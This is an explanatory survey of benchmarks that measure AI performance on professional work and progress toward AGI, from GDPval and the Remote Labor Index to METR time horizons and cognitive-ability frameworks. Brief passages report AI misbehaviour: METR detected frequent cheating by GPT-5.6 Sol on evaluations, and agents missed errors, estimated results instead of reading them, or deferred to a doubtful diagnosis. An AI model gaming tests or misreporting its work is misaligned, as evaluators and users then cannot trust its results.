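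With this much disagreement, small gaps between models mean little. A rough calculation from the 70.8% figure, ignoring ties, puts the margin of error on a 2025 score at about 3 to 5 points, depending on how much a model's success varies from task to task. Claude Opus 4.1's lead of almost 9 points over GPT-5 is therefore probably real. If OpenAI graded the later models the same way, the 3-point gap between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 in wins plus ties could easily be chance, but the 10-point gap in wins alone probably isn't.

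Disagreement among graders also pulls scores toward 50%. Suppose one deliverable is always better and graders miss this at random. Agreement of 71% would then mean that each grader is wrong about 18% of the time, and a model whose work was better on every task would score only about 82%. Real disagreements are partly differences of taste, so 82% isn't a firm ceiling, but we shouldn't expect even a perfect model to score 100%.

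OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time. The paper presents this as only 5 points below the rate at which human experts agreed with each other. But random choice would produce 50% agreement, and the grader's agreement above that level was about a quarter lower than the humans'. The grader was also less reliable on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

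Presentation affects the judgements too. GPT-5 often produced PDFs with stray black squares and slides with badly broken layouts. When the researchers told it to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting, the black squares disappeared and its score rose by 5 points. The instructions also asked it to check for substantive errors, so not all of the gain was cosmetic. But the model's knowledge of law and accounting had not changed, and 5 points exceeds the gap between many pairs of leading models.

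### From a score to hours saved

The paper also estimates how much time a professional would save by letting a model try first. The expert has to check the model's work and, if it isn't good enough, do the task from scratch:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the time to review its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the expert would need alone. For GPT-5, M averaged about 4.5 minutes, R 109 minutes and H 404 minutes. The paper used GPT-5's score of 39% for w, which gives an expected time of about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced a deliverable 90 times faster than the expert, but using it this way made the expert only 1.12 times faster. Using GPT-4o this way would have taken the expert longer than working alone.

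This calculation is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because an expert can often correct a weak draft without starting again. But it leaves out the damage from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

### Real freelance projects

OpenAI's experts wrote the tasks for its benchmark from experience. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which had made Humanity's Last Exam together, instead collected jobs that freelancers had completed for clients. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) reports the results.

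The projects come from 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. The organisers started with 550 projects and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and exclude physical work, jobs that require talking to the client, and jobs whose success takes a long time to judge. One project was to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The projects took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and their median price was $200. The organisers keep 230 of them private to prevent contamination.

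Three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and judge whether it satisfies the client's brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Each rates it as failing, meeting or exceeding that standard, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI meets or exceeds the standard.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Comparing this with GDPval's 70.8% is misleading, because high agreement is easy to reach when almost every deliverable fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the deliverables would agree about 95% of the time. RLI's evaluators rarely disagreed about whether the AI's work was good enough, but that is weak evidence that they would agree on borderline cases.

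At launch the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, equivalent to six of the 240 projects. Poor quality affected 46% of the failed projects and missing or unfinished parts affected 36%. In some, a house changed its design from one picture to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and data retrieval. Progress since then has been fast:

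| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November score comes from Anthropic's published comparisons, which also list about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reproduces these comparisons.

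Better models and more generous test conditions must both have contributed to the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. In the first round, agents had an hour and $30 worth of computing for each project, and their computers had little of the relevant software. By mid-2026, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised each draft. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens (the units of text by which developers pay) cost more. Only a rerun of the older models under the new conditions would show how much of the increase came from these changes.

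The same update gives a reason for caution about replacing human evaluators with AI. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched the human acceptance rate of 3.3% on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for humans, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3% for humans. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. Catching this requires opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting it, which AI judges don't do reliably. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, so automated graders may be good enough to tell which model is better, but not whether its work is acceptable.

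### Why the two scores were so far apart

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and at most 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The settings differed somewhat, but far too little to explain the gap.

The type of output probably matters most. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, and its deliverables are mostly text and office documents, which language models handle well. Freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index more often call for animation, video or 3D design, because the organisers needed projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening. The agents also had to use less capable software, since programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux computers they were given.

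Task length alone can't account for the gap between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, although the average freelance project took about four times as long as the average GDPval task. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer. Models failed to transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a trained musician, but in minutes they could finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. Hours of human work may therefore be a poor measure of difficulty outside fields such as coding.

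The freelance projects also have a stricter standard of acceptance. A GDPval grader picks the better of two deliverables, so a model can win with mediocre work if the human's is worse. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index compare the AI's work with work that met a professional standard, and also judge whether a client would accept it. Deciding by majority vote can lower scores further when evaluators disagree. If one evaluator in three favoured the AI on every project, averaging their judgements would give 33%, but a majority vote would give zero.

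Neither score estimates how much remote work AI can do, because neither set of tasks is a random sample of that work. GDPval could separate the models of 2025, but by early 2026 it was approaching saturation. Scores on the Remote Labor Index were at first too close to zero to separate most models well, since a single project was worth 0.4 points and most models were within a few projects of zero. The organisers therefore also had evaluators compare the AI systems' deliverables with each other, which showed steady improvement even while nearly all of the work was still unacceptable. Leading scores are now between 20% and 41%, so the automation rate itself separates the models well.

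### Work that comes without full instructions

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge several limits of GDPval. It covers only work done on a computer, and leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, personal data, specialised commercial software or communication with other people. The model gets one attempt, with no chance to ask questions or respond to feedback. The request also includes everything the model needs to know, whereas in an office, finding out what a manager wants can be a large part of the job.

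They tested the last of these limits by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions no longer explained where to find particular data, how to approach the problem or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The Remote Labor Index has the same limit, since it also gives the agent a complete brief and a single attempt. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even models with very high scores on such tests would change jobs without fully automating them, with professionals spending more time delegating work and checking results.

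GDPval is also becoming dated. More than half of its tasks involve web research, and about 5% concern events that were still in the future when the experts wrote the tasks. One task is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

OpenAI's GDPval v2 addresses the length of the tasks by using longer assignments based on projects in consulting, finance and design, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) objects to the choice of occupations, arguing that sampling by share of GDP is a mistake because AI will earn most of its early revenue in a few fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. Its benchmark covers those fields and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%, which leaves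 plenty of room to measure improvement. But leaving out whole sectors because they are less profitable for AI makes the benchmark a worse guide to generality, even if it is useful to investors.

The research organisation Epoch AI has gone furthest toward testing whether models can find the context for themselves. It gives them tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standards it expects of human work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. One small organisation's work is a narrow sample, but its staff know what a finished job should look like. In a later round, none of the six models tested, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the standard Epoch sets for an employee (Hong, 2026,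 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

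## Long professional tasks carried out by AI agents

A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, released the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam* in June 2026 (Sun, Han et al., 2026). It is meant to cover almost every kind of professional work done on a computer, and to be scored without human graders. Epoch AI's tests were narrower, covering the work of one small organisation. *Agents' Last Exam* tests AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by running programs, editing files and operating a mouse and keyboard.

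### How the Berkeley team built the exam

The team started from the official US classification of occupations and from O\*NET, the database that OpenAI also used for GDPval. They used a small language model to pick out from the O\*NET entries the occupations whose main products can be made on a computer and checked objectively. This left 117 of the 867 occupations in the classification. The team grouped these into 51 subfields by field, method and type of product, added four newer subfields that the classification doesn't yet include, and sorted all 55 into 13 industry groups.

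The Berkeley team then used this map to look for gaps in earlier benchmarks. MMLU covers 26 of the 55 subfields, Humanity's Last Exam 20, GDPval 16 and the Remote Labor Index 14. Even together, 16 earlier benchmarks leave 13 subfields uncovered. The gap is real, but its size depends on where the team drew the boundaries between subfields. They designed their own exam to cover all 55, but it covers them thinly, with an average of about 27 tasks per subfield, of which fewer than three are public.

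More than 250 experts supplied the material, mostly projects that had originally taken them days or weeks. Each task passes through five stages, only some of which are reviews:

1. An advisory committee recruits specialists from each field.
2. A specialist submits a past project, with its input files, the software it needs, the expected output and a way to score it.
3. Reviewers accept the proposal or send it back for revision, much as they would a conference paper.
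4. Engineers turn it into a working test on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and try it out.
5. A committee of experts checks the reference answer and whether the scoring is too strict or too lenient.

At launch, 323 of the 1,490 tasks were still waiting for the last stage. Of the rest, the team published 150 and keeps 1,017 private. It plans to release private tasks gradually as it retires public ones. The tasks are slightly less varied than the total implies, since some are versions of the same job. One machining job, for example, comes with 18 different workpieces.

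### Scoring the files an agent produces

The team rejected open-ended tasks because a program can only score work that has a checkable result. Rebuilding an existing game would qualify, because a script can compare the maps and characters with the original, but "Design a role-playing game with monsters" would not. Like the closed questions in Humanity's Last Exam, tasks with checkable results are easy to score but don't test judgements such as which game is worth making.

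Most tasks combine a basic check with a score from 0 to 1. In the machining job, the agent writes instructions for a cutting machine. If a simulation shows the tool hitting something it shouldn't, the score is zero. Otherwise a program compares the simulated part with a reference part at 10,000 points on the surface:

score = 0.70 × *a* + 0.30 × *b*

Here *a* is the share of points within 0.3 mm of the reference and *b* is the share within 2 mm. A part with 80% of its points within 0.3 mm and all of them within 2 mm would score 0.86. This partial credit counts toward the agent's *mean score* but not its *full-pass rate*, the share of tasks with full credit.

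Ordinary code grades about 93% of the jobs. For the rest, such as animations and rendered scenes, an AI judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the output.

An agent can score zero for reasons that have little to do with skill. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to transcribe an orchestral recording. It exported a music file but apparently not the required printable score or screenshot, so it got zero without the program comparing any notes. In another task, it set up a simulation of plastic flowing into a mould but estimated some of the results instead of reading them from the finished simulation. It scored 0.48, and in this case the lost credit reflects a serious professional fault.

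### Results in June and the 59.3% in September

The public tasks come in three tiers. The table gives the best result in each column, not always from the same system. The tiers seem to share a few tasks, because their sizes add up to more than 152, the team's count of all the tasks it ran.

| Tier | Tasks | Best full-pass rate | Best mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 67.4% |
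| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 23.6% | 41.1% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 2.6% | 12.8% |
| All tiers | 152 | 24.0% | 45.8% |

A pass rate of 2.6% on the hardest tier is one task out of 38. The rate is low partly because the team selected the hardest jobs for this tier, and most agents pass none of them. Selection also lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam. In the team's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 passed a larger share of the full pool, which includes private tasks, than of the public set, because the public set contains the entire hardest tier.

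In September 2026 OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. This is almost certainly a mean score over all tiers, so it is not directly comparable with the 2.6% figure. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does not give the tier or the measure, but the company's earlier announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol indicates both. It gave Sol a score of 53.6, 13.1 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, which implies 40.5 for Fable 5. That matches Fable 5's mean score over all tiers in the Berkeley results (40.5%), whereas its full-pass rate was 22.0%. The September table repeats Sol's 53.6, which suggests that it uses the same measure, although it now lists Fable 5 at 48.7%, perhaps from a different run.

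Astra's 59.3% should therefore be compared with the June figure of 45.8%. The gain is 13.5 points in about three months, which is fast but much less dramatic. Full-pass rates rose by a similar amount. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the exam, lists rates of 34.2% for Astra and 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with a best of 24.0% in June.

Scores are higher again on a later version of the exam, 1.1. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* reports a full-pass rate of 45.9% and a mean score of 77.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and a full-pass rate of 42.6% for Astra. Astra probably did not improve between the versions, because the older percentages are consistent with a set of 152 tasks and the newer ones with a set of 122, which would mean Astra passed 52 tasks both times.

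### The model, the harness and the causes of failure

Sun and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness. Twelve models run in one harness had full-pass rates from 4.3% to 21.1%, while GPT-5.5's rate ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% across five harnesses. But the first range is wider partly because the twelve models include some weak ones. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, a rival product. That 7.2-point difference is larger than the 6-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in a shared harness. The choice of harness can therefore change the ranking of leading models, though its effect here is far smaller than it was for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

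The team also used AI models to sort Opus 4.7's failures by cause. A wrong strategy accounted for 30%, gaps in specialist knowledge for 25%, and giving up early for 17%. The remaining failures included calculation errors, badly formatted output and invented data. This breakdown only moderately supports the conclusion Sun and colleagues draw from it, that specialist knowledge is the main bottleneck, because wrong strategies and giving up early together caused nearly twice as many failures.

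### Short requests and long files

The instructions in Agents' Last Exam state exactly which files the agent must deliver, but requests at work are usually vaguer. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, October 2026) describes a benchmark of such vaguer requests, built by Surge AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. It has 50 tasks in healthcare and 80 in finance, all written by professionals in those fields. The average request is 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, and it comes with 20 to 26 files, some of them irrelevant or out of date. The agent must work out what the job is without asking questions.

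The task writers estimate that a professional would need an average of 13.6 hours for a healthcare task and 16.6 hours for a finance task. Nobody timed professionals doing the work. A few very long tasks raise the healthcare average, and the median healthcare estimate is between 5 and 10 hours.

In one finance task, the agent has to decide whether anything should stop a firm from sending a new client its first fund reports that day. One of the 13 files is a screenshot that gives a share price in South African cents. Someone had entered the price as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors, with a net effect of $132,000, and recommended holding the reports back. It missed the $25.7 million error and reported that it had found no other obstacle.

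In a healthcare task, a clinician asks for an interpretation of lab results before discharging a patient with "textbook" Bell's palsy, a usually harmless weakness of the face. The chart also mentions neck pain after lifting furniture and slightly slurred speech, which could be signs of a torn artery and a stroke. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included a possible vascular cause, but also the line "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and it concluded that discharging the patient was reasonable. A licensing-exam question on the same case would ask for the diagnosis, which would suggest that it was in doubt.

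An AI judge based on Claude Opus 4.8 opens the delivered files and checks them against a list of criteria. The median task has about 48 criteria in healthcare and 58 in finance, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of its attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. GPT-6 Astra came second with 11.6% and 21.5%. The median of the 30 configurations tested passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance. With only 80 finance tasks, the margin of error on a score near 24% could be as large as 9 percentage points, so the order of the leaders in finance is uncertain.

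### All-or-nothing scoring

A pass rate of 24% sounds like the work of a poor employee, but it is compatible with getting nearly everything right. Suppose that an agent meets each criterion with probability *p*, and that success on one criterion has no bearing on success on another. The chance of meeting all *n* criteria is then *p*ⁿ:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Passes with 4 criteria | Passes with 50 criteria |
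|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 81% | 8% |
| 97% | 89% | 22% |
| 99% | 96% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 95% |

With 50 criteria, improving from 97% to 99% on each one nearly triples the pass rate. Strict scores can therefore stay close to zero for years while the work improves, then rise steeply without any sudden change in its quality. A professional who met each criterion 97% of the time would also pass only 22% of the tasks. Neither Finley and colleagues nor the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam report a human baseline.

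Treating criteria as independent is a simplification, because mistakes tend to come in groups. An agent that uses the wrong interest rate will get every figure that depends on it wrong, while one that has understood the case will probably meet most of the criteria. DAYJOB's looser scores show this. Claude Opus 5.5 had a strict pass rate of 24.7% in healthcare. If each task had 50 independent criteria, that rate would imply that about 60% of attempts missed at most one criterion and that nearly all met at least 90%. The actual figures were 37.8% and 62.4%.

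*APEX-Agents* shows the same clustering on shorter tasks. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Experts estimated that a typical task would take one to two hours. Each task has about four criteria, and a model must meet all of them to pass. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of tasks. If meeting one criterion were independent of meeting the others, it would have needed to meet about 70% of criteria to pass that many tasks. It met only 39.5% on average, because it met every criterion on some tasks and very few on others.

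The best pass rates on DAYJOB, APEX-Agents and the June round of Agents' Last Exam all happen to be about 24%. Gemini 3 Flash reached this rate on mostly short tasks that often required a single figure or a brief message, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached it on tasks that were several times longer and had more than ten times as many requirements.

Vidgen and colleagues also ran every task eight times. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of tasks at least once, but no model passed more than 13.4% on all eight tries. An employer who can check the work and rerun the agent would care about the first figure, while one who has to rely on a single attempt would care more about the second.

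Under strict scoring, errors by the judge also matter more as the number of criteria grows. In a check against human experts, the APEX-Agents judge wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that the work had met. If such errors were independent, about 93% of perfect work would pass with four criteria, but only 38% would pass with 50. DAYJOB uses a different judge that can recompute figures and inspect files, so its error rate may be much lower, but Finley and colleagues do not report a comparison with human graders.

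Their defence of the strict rule is that some criteria matter more than others. If 95% were enough, an agent could pass the fund-report task even if it told the client's manager that the reports could go out earlier than they should. This is a good argument against just lowering the pass mark, but it also suggests a better rule, in which agents must meet the decisive criteria and earn partial credit for the minor ones. Many tasks in Agents' Last Exam already work roughly this way. In the machining simulation, for example, a collision reduces the score to zero, but a slightly rough surface does not.

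### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit of time instead of a percentage. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. METR estimates how long people take on many tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve along which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The curve has this general form:

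chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success, so a long horizon does not mean reliable work at that length. With a horizon of 27 hours and an invented *k* of 1, the model would succeed on 75% of 9-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks. An 80% success rate would require tasks of less than 7 hours.

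This unit has no ceiling at 100%, so testers can add longer tasks as models improve and stay on the same scale. METR's report of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimates that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, so either growth has sped up or the new, harder tasks used for the 27-hour figure have shifted the scale a little.

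METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. The figure does not carry over to other professions. If it did, the leading models would pass well over half of DAYJOB's tasks, which take professionals about 14 to 17 hours, but the best one passes about a quarter. All-or-nothing scoring must explain part of this difference, and the vague requests may explain some of it too. Task length may also be a poor guide to difficulty outside software, as it was on the Remote Labor Index.

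Cheating can also distort the estimate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. The resulting time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated those attempts. An automatic scorer counts a cheating run as a success, so the problem could affect any of these benchmarks, and it could get worse as agents get better at finding shortcuts.

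### Whether agents improve with experience

The benchmarks above start the agent afresh on each task, so they cannot measure whether it learns from its mistakes, as a new employee usually can. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), by a team that includes researchers at University College London, instead gives the agent successive assignments in the same job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, and each task has five levels, one per assignment.

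In one task, an engineer's team uses an old version of a computer chip design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares them for a security review, and writes a notice to customers. Later levels depend on files and findings from earlier ones. The agent can keep notes and reusable procedures from one task to the next, but the model does not change.

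Each level has about 27 criteria on average, and an agent has to meet all of them to reach the next level. If it fails, the remaining levels count as failed too. The team ran 17 combinations of model and harness through the whole exam twice. In the first run, agents had one attempt at each level. In the second, an agent that failed a level learned which category of criteria it had missed and could try once more.

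The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 42.2% of the levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second. The median gain was 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved much more, from 27.0% to 40.2%. One combination did 1.3 points worse in the second run, but a second attempt is unlikely to lower the score, so differences of that size are probably noise.

Even in the second run, Opus 5 finished all five levels in only 23.3% of tasks. Compounding again explains most of this low rate, rather than a failure to build on experience. In the first run, Opus 5 passed the first level in 79% of tasks, then passed the second to fifth levels in 62%, 76%, 67% and 80% of the tasks where it reached them. An agent that passed every level 72% of the time would finish about 20% of tasks, as Opus 5 did in that run. Its pass rates did not fall steadily from level to level, but they do not show that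 it was learning either, because later levels have more criteria and the agent only reaches them on tasks it has handled well so far.

The 5.3-point gain isn't clear evidence of learning either. Some of it must come from having another attempt, and some from a hint about where the mistake was. The exam's designers acknowledge that measuring what agents gain from retained knowledge would require a separate comparison, in which the same agent does the same tasks with the same feedback but has its accumulated notes erased before each new task.

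## Tests of cognitive abilities compared with samples of people

A professional task is a poor test of any single ability, such as learning, because an agent needs many abilities to finish it and can fail through a weakness in any of them. Some researchers therefore want to test basic abilities such as memory, attention and reasoning one at a time. They also point out that there are hundreds of disciplines and occupations, and that new ones keep appearing. If a short list of abilities underlies performance in all these fields, good measurements of those abilities could predict how a system would do in a field that nobody had tested.

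A subject score can also hide a missing ability. A model that has read thousands of solved physics problems may answer a new one by reasoning or by recalling a similar solution, and it gets the same mark either way. In *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, Lothian (2026) describes this confusion of recall with reasoning as the premise of a Google DeepMind competition to find better tests. A good test of reasoning would use problems so unfamiliar that recall is little help.

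### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues, who set the bar for AGI at a well-educated adult, took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory from a century of test results. They used factor analysis, which takes many people's scores on many tests and identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group is evidence of an underlying ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow it.

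The "AGI score" of Hendrycks and colleagues gives 10 points to each of ten broad abilities:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | judge whether a shopper knows that the chips in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
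| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | multiply three numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

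At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from tests with images or sound, which GPT-4 could not process. Neither model could store new experiences. Hendrycks and colleagues think this may be the biggest obstacle to AGI and argue that developers work around it with "capability contortions". One is to keep everything the model needs in its context window, the text it can take in at once. This becomes expensive and unreliable when a job depends on weeks of experience. Another is to give the model a search engine, which prevents some invented facts but doesn't improve its memory.

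The score comes from people's judgements about a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may disagree. Without fixed questions, it is harder for developers to train for the test, but progress is also harder to track because a stricter grader would give the same model a lower score.

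Most graduates would score below 100%, because a perfect score requires mastering every area on the list, which a college degree does not guarantee. Hendrycks and colleagues report no scores for real people, so GPT-5's 57% does not show how far it was behind an actual graduate.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the paper, describes some of its decisions, including how much weight each measure gets, as "fairly arbitrary" in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*. He also warns that developers can game benchmarks. He signed the paper because he supports the effort to describe a mind as flexible as a human one, and he considers definitions based on profits or jobs misguided. He hopes researchers will keep replacing the measures with better ones. Different weights would moderately change GPT-5's score, which would fall to 52% if memory storage counted double and rise to 60% if speed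 did not count.

The project's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newer model's score would depend mostly on memory, perception and speed, which account for 39 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a newer model could not score higher there, even though GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem mentioned in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

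### When one ability is very weak

Because the AGI score is a simple average, a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues note this and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) proposes a different average. He argues that strength in one ability cannot make up for the absence of another, because abilities depend on each other, as reasoning does on working memory.

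His measure uses the generalised mean. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

Mₚ = ( (*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n* )^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* determines how far a strong ability can offset a weak one. With *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary arithmetic mean, and with *p* = −1 the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* becomes more and more negative it approaches the lowest of the scores. The table shows a system that scores 90 on nine abilities and much less on the tenth:

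| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83 | 77 | 67 |
| 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 |
| 1 | 81 | 57 | 9 |

Fourati does not choose between these means. He averages Mₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives about 70 for the system in the middle row. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%. (The 58% is a point higher than in the current version of the original paper.)

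The size of that fall depends heavily on how zeros are handled. GPT-5's score for memory storage is zero, which would make its geometric and harmonic means zero as well. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with 10⁻⁶. If he had used a floor of 1 point out of 100, which no grader could distinguish from 10⁻⁶ by testing a model's memory, GPT-5 would have scored about 36% instead of 24%.

Fourati also notes that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%. Two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance, and the puzzles test only a small part of the ten abilities.

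A weakness in memory could plausibly disable a whole system, but this is not true of every ability on the list. A deaf adult who scored zero in auditory processing and full marks in everything else would have an arithmetic mean of 90 and a harmonic mean of zero, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. A measure like Fourati's therefore needs an argument for which abilities are essential, and CHC theory does not provide one.

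### DeepMind's percentiles

DeepMind's framework, from Burnell and colleagues, uses a different list of ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics and reading are not separate faculties. Testers would record speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

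The framework has a three-stage protocol. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty, vary in format and include some that people find easy. Testers should keep all the tasks private and have an independent party check them and the results.

A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least completed upper secondary school, the equivalent of a US high-school diploma. This standard is much lower than the mastery Hendrycks and colleagues require for 100%, and lower than the one in DeepMind's own Levels of AGI, which compares systems with people skilled at each task.

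In the last stage, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. These ten percentiles are the system's *cognitive profile*. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the best human score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

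They describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people it outperforms at planning may not be the people it outperforms at social cognition. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, a system exactly at the median on all ten would outperform only about 9% of people on all ten, and the other 91% would be better than it on at least one. Median scores on every faculty are therefore weak evidence that a system could replace a typical person, who is likely to be above the median on some of them.

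Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole AI system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But if a system can search the web during a history test, the result no longer measures its memory. At a minimum, they require that the people in the sample get the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test would then measure how well the people and the system can search.

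According to Burnell and colleagues, earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Good tests already exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge. The big gaps are in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests are public, so models may have trained on them. The paper contains no results for real systems, and its three example profiles are hypothetical.

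To fill the gaps, DeepMind ran its competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Entrants built tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition and tried them on leading models. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

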